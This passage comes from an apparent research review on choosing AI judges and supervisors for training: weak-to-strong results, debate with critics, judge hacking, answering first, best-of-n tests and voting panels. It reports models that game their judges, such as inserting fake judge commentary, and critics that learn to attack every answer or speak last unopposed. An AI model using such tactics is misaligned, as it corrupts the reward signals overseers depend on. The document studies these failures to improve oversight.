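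Before training, the "weak" supervisors were more accurate than the students, with an average of 79.2% against 75.1%. Training raised the students' average to 82.5%. Goel and colleagues dropped three other supervisors from the analysis because, on some tasks, they were less accurate than the student and made it worse. Performance gap recovered can be positive even when training makes the student less accurate. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 85%, and the student falls from 75% to 70%. The student has still recovered 40% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Anyone using a strong current model as the student should therefore compare its accuracy after training with its accuracy before, as well as with the supervisor's.

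### Filtering the labels

Burns and colleagues trained students only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this stopped helping once the labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports much better results from a separate predictor that uses the supervisor's internal activity to estimate whether each label is correct. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the labels this predictor trusted did as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better. Each trained student could then supervise the next. If this works more widely, a supervisor whose mistakes are easy to detect could be a better choice than a slightly more accurate one.

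Filtering out wrong labels can also remove useful questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that the remaining questions may be lower in quality, leaving the student weak on hard ones. Improving both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100% of the gap in mathematics for some models.

A fair comparison between supervisors should keep the number of labels and the student's training settings the same, because both can affect whether the student outperforms its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in large distillation experiments, adding more labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable than the supervisor. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in simple models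 a student can beat its supervisor just because its training has better regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its labels.

*Allspark* (2026) describes several newer methods that measure how reinforcement learning changed a weak model and use that change, instead of the weak model's labels, to guide the strong one. Their success depends on what the weak model learned in training, so it is less informative about whether that model would be a good judge.

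### Debates that improve the labels

Debate can help a weak supervisor produce better labels. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argued for and against an answer to a science question. The weak supervisor judged the debate by reading their final explanations and deciding whether the answer was correct, and the student trained on these decisions as labels.

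Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also used debates to train the supervisor. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued over each answer for three turns. The researchers then trained Qwen-7B as the supervisor, using the correct labels and the debate transcripts. They trained four such supervisors, each on a different set of debates, and trained a Qwen-14B student on the average of their labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

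| Task | Supervisor without debate | Student, no debate | Student, one debate-trained supervisor | Student, four debate-trained supervisors | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

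On SciQ, the full method raised the share of the gap recovered from 44.1% to 76.5%, but this was a gain of only 1.1 points of accuracy because the whole gap was 3.4 points. The preference results mean little, because even the student trained on correct labels did about as well as guessing between two options.

One debate-trained supervisor added at most 0.2 points, so most of the improvement came from using four. The variety of debates seems to have mattered, since four supervisors trained on the same debates did hardly better than one. But Lang and colleagues did not report testing four supervisors trained without debates, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the arguments and how much from averaging. Debates longer than three turns made the student less accurate, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the debaters' difficulty with long transcripts.

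The debaters were also copies of the student's original model. Their arguments could give the supervisor knowledge it lacked, but they could also pass on the student's mistakes, which would then end up in the student's training labels. Using debaters from another family would test whether this matters.

### From a good labeller to a good judge

If a supervisor and its student have both learned the same wrong formula, the supervisor's labels reinforce the error. Similarly, a judge tends to accept a proposer's mistake when it would make the same one. Measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer is therefore useful for choosing either a supervisor or a judge.

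A student can average out a supervisor's random mistakes over thousands of labels, but someone who needs a verdict on a single answer can't. A model that mislabels a random fifth of its examples might train an excellent student and still be wrong about one answer in five as a judge.

Weak-to-strong results also can't show how a judge responds to arguments, because the supervisor labels examples without seeing any arguments. A model's record as a labeller, like a similarity score, doesn't predict whether a critic would correct its mistakes or persuade it to change correct verdicts.

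The comparison is weakest when the student can learn to exploit the supervisor. In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the labels are fixed before the student starts learning, but a judge that keeps giving verdicts during training is open to judge hacking. Burns and colleagues trained models to predict human preferences but left training another model to score well with them to future work. Kenton and colleagues did train a model against its judge. They also tried a weaker judge, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and its visible response limited to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts held up much less well during training than the normal judge's, even with a critic.

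Training a small student on each candidate judge's labels is still a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, as long as some correct labels are available to test the students. It can rule out candidates whose mistakes the student readily learns. The remaining candidates should then take the pilot test with a critic, because that test requires them to respond to arguments.

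## Choosing a judge whose verdicts train the model

A model in training shifts towards whatever earns reward, so a judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers soon goes out of date. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of a model's careless wrong answers and 90% of the wrong answers that read well. If only 5% of the wrong answers read well, the judge's false-positive rate is 14%. But those answers earn the most reward, so training makes them more common. The false-positive rate rises to 50% once half of the wrong answers read well, and to 82% once nine in ten do, even though the judge hasn't changed.

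In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem and the judge scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, whether or not they are right, so the model can learn to give wrong answers that the judge scores highly without intending to deceive it.

### What a fixed test leaves out

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's flaws a model exploits first. Several of their judges accepted some kinds of answer that contained no attempt at the problem, even though they only had to compare a small model's answers with the correct ones. The model almost never wrote such answers by itself, so the researchers added varying amounts of them to its earlier training data, then trained it on the judges' verdicts.

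The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of bad answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × chance that the judge accepts them

The runs had 256 answers per step. A kind of bad answer that the model writes 0.3% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns reward about 0.7 times per step. A kind that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns reward about six times per step, so it should take over first. The kind that the judge accepted most often took over first in only 6 of the 12 runs. A judge's worst flaw may therefore do no harm if the model rarely finds it, and a milder flaw can ruin a run if the model already tends to write answers that exploit it.

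A judge's accuracy on the model's ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would learn to exploit it. On hard problems, exploitation took over all three runs with a judge that scored 0.979 and one of three with a judge that scored 0.933. It took over only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of the answers there, so an accepted answer stood out from its group and influenced the model about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. This is a concern because people need oversight most on hard tasks.

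Whether a judge reasons before scoring also matters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 judges, some that reasoned before scoring and some that didn't, to reproduce the scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to chatbot responses. Fine-tuning made the two kinds of judge perform much more alike on a fixed test, but they still produced very different results when used to train other models. As training went on, models trained by the non-reasoning judges got higher scores from their own judge but lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained by the reasoning judges also did well with gpt-oss-120b, though partly because they had learned to fool it too.

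### Adding a critic during training

The best evidence that a critic can protect a judge comes from the 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. A fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ruled on whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the model in training also played the critic. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. In practice, the benefit could be larger than two percentage points, because accuracy without a critic peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with debate stayed near its peak for much longer. The researchers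 could find the peak because they had the true answers, but a developer who needs a judge usually doesn't have them and could easily train past it.

The transcripts suggest why the baseline failed. The model began adding fake commentary from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and about 90% of them contained it by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, solutions from late in training had no fake commentary, although some still skipped steps.

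Two differences in training make it harder to compare the debate runs with the baseline. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training could by itself delay judge hacking, and the team reports no baseline at the lower rate. The team's estimate of a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak is also too high, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The experiment had three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

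The judge wasn't much weaker than the model, either. It solved 67% of the fresh problems by itself, so the model finished about eight percentage points ahead. The experiment provides little evidence about a judge that solves half as many problems as the model.

Both are also Gemini models, with similar architectures and training data. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a person or an unrelated model might fail in different ways when judging a much stronger system. The set-up is realistic for developers that use their previous model as the judge. But the study didn't test a judge from another family, so it's unclear whether being from the same family made this judge easier or harder to hack.

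#### A weaker judge and an extra turn

The team weakened Flash Lite by having it give short verdicts without step-by-step reasoning, and the model hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the weakened judge's MCC, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, the model was nearly as accurate as when it trained with the normal judge and a critic alone. In early tests with the normal judge, letting the proposer reply made no difference.

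The weakened judge with the reply started with a lower MCC than the normal judge with a critique, but its MCC fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues think the rate of decline may matter more for accuracy than the starting level. If they are right, a developer should prefer a mediocre judge whose performance holds steady to a good one that quickly gets worse.

The arguments were often poor. The critic invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer made accusations in return. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read a reply. The extra turn therefore helped compensate for a weak judge, although it did not produce the careful debate the researchers had hoped for.

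### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic that earns more whenever the judge rejects an answer gains by discrediting right answers as well as wrong ones.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the work that the model's accuracy then collapsed. They solved this by penalising critiques over a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar peak accuracy, though the critic became more aggressive at 150. But a short limit prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The team thinks judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

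In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic, and Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker of two judges. With the Llama judge, debate training on mathematics problems improved the proposer more than training without a critic, but less than training on true answers. After the first 50 steps of the four-turn version, however, the judge's accuracy fell sharply because it increasingly rejected correct answers.

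The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. In the four-turn version, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was also the judge, the same thing happened more slowly and less severely.

Training compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another, so only the difference in reward matters. This is why the proposer kept improving under a judge that rejected so many right answers. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.25 more on average than a wrong one. A lenient judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones gives a difference of 0.40. Harshness weakens the signal without reversing it, as long as right answers still do better than wrong ones. The harsh judge would be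 useless for deciding whether to release an answer, because it rejects most right answers.

#### Why the two results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues used the harder questions from MATH, an older benchmark, and their model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well. To leave room for improvement, they limited each output to 768 tokens, including the model's private reasoning. Kenton's team argues that this artificially weakened the model, whereas their own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton's team also used more capable models and updated all of their parameters.

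This is plausible, since a critic that can rarely find a real error has little to gain from looking for one. But the length of the critiques is an equally good explanation. A limit of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, and Kenton's critic also hacked the judge until the team limited it to 150 words. Without that limit, the two experiments might have had similar results.

Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no reward for honesty and spoke last. They expect other models to behave similarly under the same rules. Kenton's team saw a benefit from letting the proposer reply last, which fits this explanation. No experiment has varied the difficulty, the length limit and the order of speeches separately, so the cause is still unknown. Wells and colleagues also used only one random seed and spent more effort on the debate prompts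 than on the baseline prompts.

#### Whether to train the critic

A developer could avoid the problem by leaving the critic untrained. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) found support for this in an experiment that selected among samples, which is cheaper than training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the experiment selected those that did best with a judge from another model family. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone made them less accurate. When the judge also saw an ordinary critique, selection made them more accurate, and choosing the most damaging critiques added almost no further improvement.

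Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where using a fixed critic did no better than using none. The two results may not conflict. Selecting the best of a few answers puts mild pressure on a judge, and a fixed critic may be enough to counter it. But over a long training run, the model can learn to write solutions that the same critic never faults. A fixed critic is safer for the judge and takes fewer resources to test, so it makes sense to try one first and watch whether it keeps finding errors.

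It is also worth checking that the judge responds to good critiques. Kenton's team used the true labels to train one critic to decide whether solutions were right, and it learned reasonably well. A critic rewarded instead for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too unresponsive or too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from, and a better critic can't help much with such a judge.

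### Judge quality or the capability gap

If judge hacking happens because the judge is weaker than the model, a judge that works today will fail as the model improves, and the developer will have to keep replacing it. If it depends on the judge's own quality, one good judge could serve for several generations of models. Kenton and colleagues favour the first account, saying that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Their results with a weakened judge don't settle the question, because weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap between it and the model.

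Wang tried to separate the two by training two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against different judges in 12 pairings. The problems were school mathematics, and there was no critic. Because some judges accept many wrong answers from the start, Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of the remaining room for error that training used up:

fooled fraction = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

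For the judge in the pictures example, the rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 22% to 54%, so the fooled fraction was 0.32 / 0.78, or 0.41. A judge that ends up accepting every wrong answer has a fooled fraction of 1.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training suffered less. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction late in training was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge also did better. But judges of about the same size from different families varied widely, as these results with the 0.5-billion-parameter model show:

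| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate late | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

The judge that held up best belongs to the same family as the model in training, so choosing an unrelated judge is no protection if that judge is worse at the task. The result doesn't show that a related judge is safer, because this judge also had the highest AUC and Wang trained no models from other families.

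#### Why the two accounts remain tangled

Wang defined the judge's lead over the model as

lead = log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the model's accuracy

Only two models went through training, so across the 12 pairings the lead is the judge's quality minus one of two constants, and the lead and the judge's quality mostly rise and fall together. The lead had a weaker correlation with the fooled fraction (−0.30) than the judge's quality did, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and models.

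One comparison counts against the gap account. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. If the size of the lead determined how long a judge lasted, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted longer, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter judge took about 90.

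Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model, though, and the only smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, solved about as many problems as the model it judged. The gap in ability could still matter a great deal when the judge is clearly weaker. Testing that would require several models, some much more capable and some much less capable than the same set of judges.

Unexpectedly, no pairing improved accuracy on fresh problems by more than four points, even early in training. When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so its judges were at least part of the reason it had gained less. The smaller model made no clear progress even with true answers. The study is therefore better evidence about how much a judge comes to accept than about how much a model could have learned.

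For a developer, AUC on the model's current answers is still a sensible first filter. Wang tested this on three judges held back until the end, and AUC ranked them correctly. A random ranking would be correct one time in six, so this isn't strong confirmation.

### Errors that carry over to other judges

Replacing a hacked judge with one from another family helps only if the new judge rejects the wrong answers that the old one accepted. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, which judged its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained on those verdicts. Zhou restricted the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval didn't rise in this way.

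Zhou then showed the answers to judges not used in the training. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its Youden's J, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the false-positive rate.

| Judge | False-positive rate, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the same model) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
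| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |

Every judge became worse at telling right from wrong, including the two from other families. On Wang's measure, the fooled fraction would be 0.73 for the original judge, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.17 for Llama. Llama looks much more resistant, but it also accepted fewer right answers than before, so its J fell almost as low as the others'. The largest Qwen judge kept the highest J, so in this experiment a more capable judge from the same family was a better replacement than either unrelated model, though none of them was good.

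Zhou also trained the Qwen model against the Llama judge from the start. After training, the judge's approval rate exceeded the model's accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with 61 when the model judged itself, so changing the judge's family reduced the gap by about a third. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama model trained by a Qwen judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

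Hacking doesn't happen in every training run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B judging itself, the judge's approval rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. A single run without hacking is therefore little reassurance about a judge.

#### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is

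approval = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × (1 − *t*)

The last term can't be negative and *f* can't exceed 1, so approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. With 20% accuracy, the limit is 80 points, and Zhou observed a difference of 74. When the model could reason freely, it was right about 84% of the time, so the limit was about 16 points, and the observed difference was 9.

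Low accuracy therefore leaves the most room for hacking. High accuracy limits how misleading the average can be, but the judge can be wrong about any particular answer. In the run where the model could reason freely, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

### Having the judge answer first

For tasks with one definite answer, Zhou found that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it must first write down its own final answer and can accept the proposed one only if the two match. Under this rule the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to solve the problem itself before scoring. It could see the proposed answer in both cases. Zhou concludes that a judge tends to adopt the answer in front of it unless it has already committed to one.

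The first figure shows that instructing a judge to think independently is not enough. The 1.2% was measured on the wrong answers to only 128 problems, so it probably represents a single mistake. A stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposal, gave almost the same rate on 1,319 problems, which makes the result more convincing. The remedy also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, whose false-positive rate fell to 3.5%.

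It's less certain that anchoring on the proposed answer explains the whole difference, because the rule for accepting an answer also changed. The judge could give any score in the first case but could accept only an answer that matched its own in the second. A lenient judge that solved the problem correctly could still approve a different answer under the first rule, but not under the second. This hardly matters when choosing a judge, since the two changes come together.

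#### The limit on its errors

Suppose the proposed answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, which means that its own answer is wrong too. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the rate at which the judge gets these problems wrong:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − *s*

Here *s* is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the proposer got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it could reason, so Zhou puts the limit at about 7%. This estimate uses the model's accuracy on all problems, but a judge may do worse on the ones its proposer failed. If the judge and proposer are related models, the two accuracies should be measured separately.

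The actual rate is usually lower than the limit because two models can make different mistakes. If *m* is the share of the judge's wrong answers that match the proposer's, then

false-positive rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*

Under this remedy, the false-positive rate is the share of the proposer's wrong answers that the judge also gives when it works alone, the same measure recommended in the section on similarity. A judge from another family has a clear advantage here if it is equally accurate and repeats fewer of the proposer's mistakes.

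#### When the judge is too weak

A judge that answers first rejects every right answer it can't find itself. Suppose it solves half of the problems, whether or not the proposer solved them, and when both are wrong, their answers match a quarter of the time. It then accepts 50% of right answers and 12.5% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.375. If the same judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when judging directly, its J is 0.40, so answering first makes it slightly worse. At a solve rate of 70%, answering first would raise its J to 0.625, a clear improvement. In this example, answering first helps when the solve rate is above 52%. That threshold is lower for a judge that is worse at judging directly.

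Zhou saw a similar threshold on programming problems. Each judge picked its favourite from 16 programs, and Zhou measured the gap between how often the judge approved its pick and how often the pick passed hidden tests. Working out a solution before judging cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The limit above doesn't strictly apply here, because many different programs can be correct and a judge can't just look for an exact match.

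The remedy has a deeper drawback for overseeing a stronger model, because a judge that accepts only its own answers is a labeller, like the weak supervisors in the previous section. This worked in Zhou's experiment because the judge could reason and solved 93% of the problems, while the model in training couldn't reason and solved 20%. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved 67% and the model reached 75%, so a judge that answered first would have rejected correct answers to the problems that only the model solved.

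A critique would also have been of no use to it. The judge could write its answer first, then read the critique and change its answer only if it can identify the step that was wrong. Zhou suggests that debate and answering first could complement each other, but hasn't tested them together. Until someone does, answering first is a good choice for problems the judge can usually solve, and a critic is probably better for those it can't.

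The remedy prevented reward hacking when it was used as the reward. Across three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy hardly rose, but the runs were short, and even a reward that used the true answers raised it by only about three points.

### Testing a judge under pressure

A developer can test a judge before paying for a training run by using best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* answers to a problem and the judge picks the best one. Arcadia Alignment and Zhou both used this method. Raising *n* selects more strongly for answers the judge approves of, much as longer training does. If the accuracy of the chosen answers rises with *n*, the judge is steering the model toward correct answers. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy falls, the judge is already rewarding errors.

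One pool of answers is enough to calculate the whole curve. With *N* answers ranked from the judge's least favourite (1) to its favourite (*N*), the chance that the answer at rank *r* wins when *n* are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, is

(*r* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With 50 answers and *n* = 10, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time. Multiplying each answer's chance by 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then adding up, gives the expected accuracy. These invented results compare two judges of the same model:

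| | Youden's J on fixed answers | Accuracy, *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 0.50 | 60% | 68% | 63% |
| Judge Y | 0.42 | 60% | 66% | 71% |

Judge X looks better on fixed answers, but some of the answers it scores highest are wrong, so Judge Y is the safer choice for training. If the final system will include a critic, the judge should also be given critiques in this test. Arcadia Alignment's full set of solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per problem, mostly for the replies. A single critique per solution is far cheaper.

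The test works best for rejecting judges, because it can reveal only errors the model already makes, while training can strengthen habits that were almost absent at first. During training, the model can also learn a trick that works on every problem, which best-of-*n* selection can miss because it treats each problem separately. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, the model's mathematical ability carried over less well to new problems, but its ability to win the judge's approval declined much less.

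Even after a judge passes, the developer should keep some problems with known answers out of training and regularly check the model's accuracy on them and the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Reward rises during both learning and hacking, so it can't serve as a warning. A second model is a poor substitute for known answers, since the errors that fool one judge often fool another. If accuracy falls for several checks in a row, the developer can return to the last good version of the model and change the judge, the critic's limits or the mix of problems before continuing.

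## Using several judges or human judges

A developer who can't find one judge that is good enough could combine several or use human judges instead. A panel of models from different families can outvote a bias that only one of them has, but not a mistake that most of them share, and leading models from different developers share many mistakes. People respond to arguments differently from models, but they cost far more and have their own biases.

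### What a vote can remove

A mixed panel can reduce the effect of family preference. If one of three judges favours the proposer's family, its vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. However, Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered the outcomes of 18.5% of paired comparisons, relative to a panel that balanced the families.

Voting helps much less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three accepts 21.6% of wrong answers (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), a majority of seven accepts 12.6%, and larger panels accept even fewer. Now suppose a fifth of the wrong answers fool every judge, and each judge independently accepts 12.5% of the rest. Each judge still accepts 30%, but a majority of three accepts 23.4% and a majority of seven accepts 20.5%. Any panel of these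 judges accepts at least 20% of wrong answers, even if it requires a unanimous vote. In Zhou's work on judge hacking, a panel from three model families still accepted 55% of wrong answers.

### The effective number of judges

Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' scores. It is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. For *n* independent judges, the variance of the average score is a single judge's variance divided by *n*. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the panel's votes carry as much information as those of a smaller independent panel:

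effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five judges with an error correlation (*r*) of 0.95 count as 5 / 4.8, or about 1.04 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/*r*. In the example where a fifth of the wrong answers fool everyone, *r* on the wrong answers is 0.58, and three judges count as 1.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, because accuracy also depends on how good the judges are.

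The cheapest panel takes several votes from one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Each model's verdicts were sampled with some randomness so that its votes could differ. The correlation between the errors of votes from the same model was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five Qwen3 votes were therefore worth about one independent vote, and five MiniMax votes about 1.3 or 1.4.

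The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the five votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43%, because voting amplifies the errors of a judge that is usually wrong. Across the same-model panels on LLMBar, accuracy predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation between votes were off by less than one.

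Replacing that judge helped far more than polling it again. The next Qwen3 model up, with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion, scored 61.7%. But a newer version of a model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain from any one MiniMax release to the next, and no judge came first on all their datasets.

### Panels from several families

Yang and colleagues also built panels of different models that used the same prompt, and these did less well than independent judges would have. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall on a larger panel of nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues had judges choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the RewardBench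 benchmark. Their panels included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as well as small open-weight models.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
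| Hossain and colleagues: five small models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different developers shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step made the panel's errors slightly more alike.

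Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 8% of questions according to the key, but the key itself is wrong on 3%. If all three answer that 3% correctly, they will all be marked wrong. Even if their other mistakes were unrelated, the measured correlation would be about 0.36. The problem is most serious for accurate judges, because bad labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Bad labels probably don't explain all of the correlation, though, because on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the people had agreed, Kohli's nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

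A judge with a different design may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two models that write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. Where one of these, Jev, made its most confident errors, the language models made the same errors in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Again, the human labels may account for part of this, since most of the judges gave lower ratings than the human raters did.

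Mixing strong and weak models produced the most independent errors in the experiments of Hossain and colleagues. The error correlation between a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07, though it couldn't have exceeded about 0.5 because the small models made many more errors. But the mixed panel was less accurate on RewardBench than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel came first, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

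### Comparing a panel with its best member

A panel is usually more accurate than its average member, but a developer who knows which member is best could just use that one. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen judges of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general reasoning, then tried all ten panels of three drawn from the best five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge, Phi-4, 89.55%. The panel got about 39 more of the 64,824 verdicts right, using roughly three times the computation. The comparison also favours the panel, because the researchers picked the best of ten after seeing the results. The worst panel scored 88.82%.

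These judges could see a reference answer, so their task was easier than judging a debate about an unsolved problem. The five best also came from only two families, Phi and Qwen. The experiment is good evidence that three similar judges add little, but it doesn't test a broad mix of families.

Kohli's panel had that mix, but it scored only 0.2 points higher than its best member on one set of questions, and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two others. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

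The best panel member varied, though, with Qwen3-32B leading on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Without correct labels for the task, a developer can't tell which judge to keep, so a panel is a reasonable precaution against choosing a poor one.

### When a panel is worth its cost

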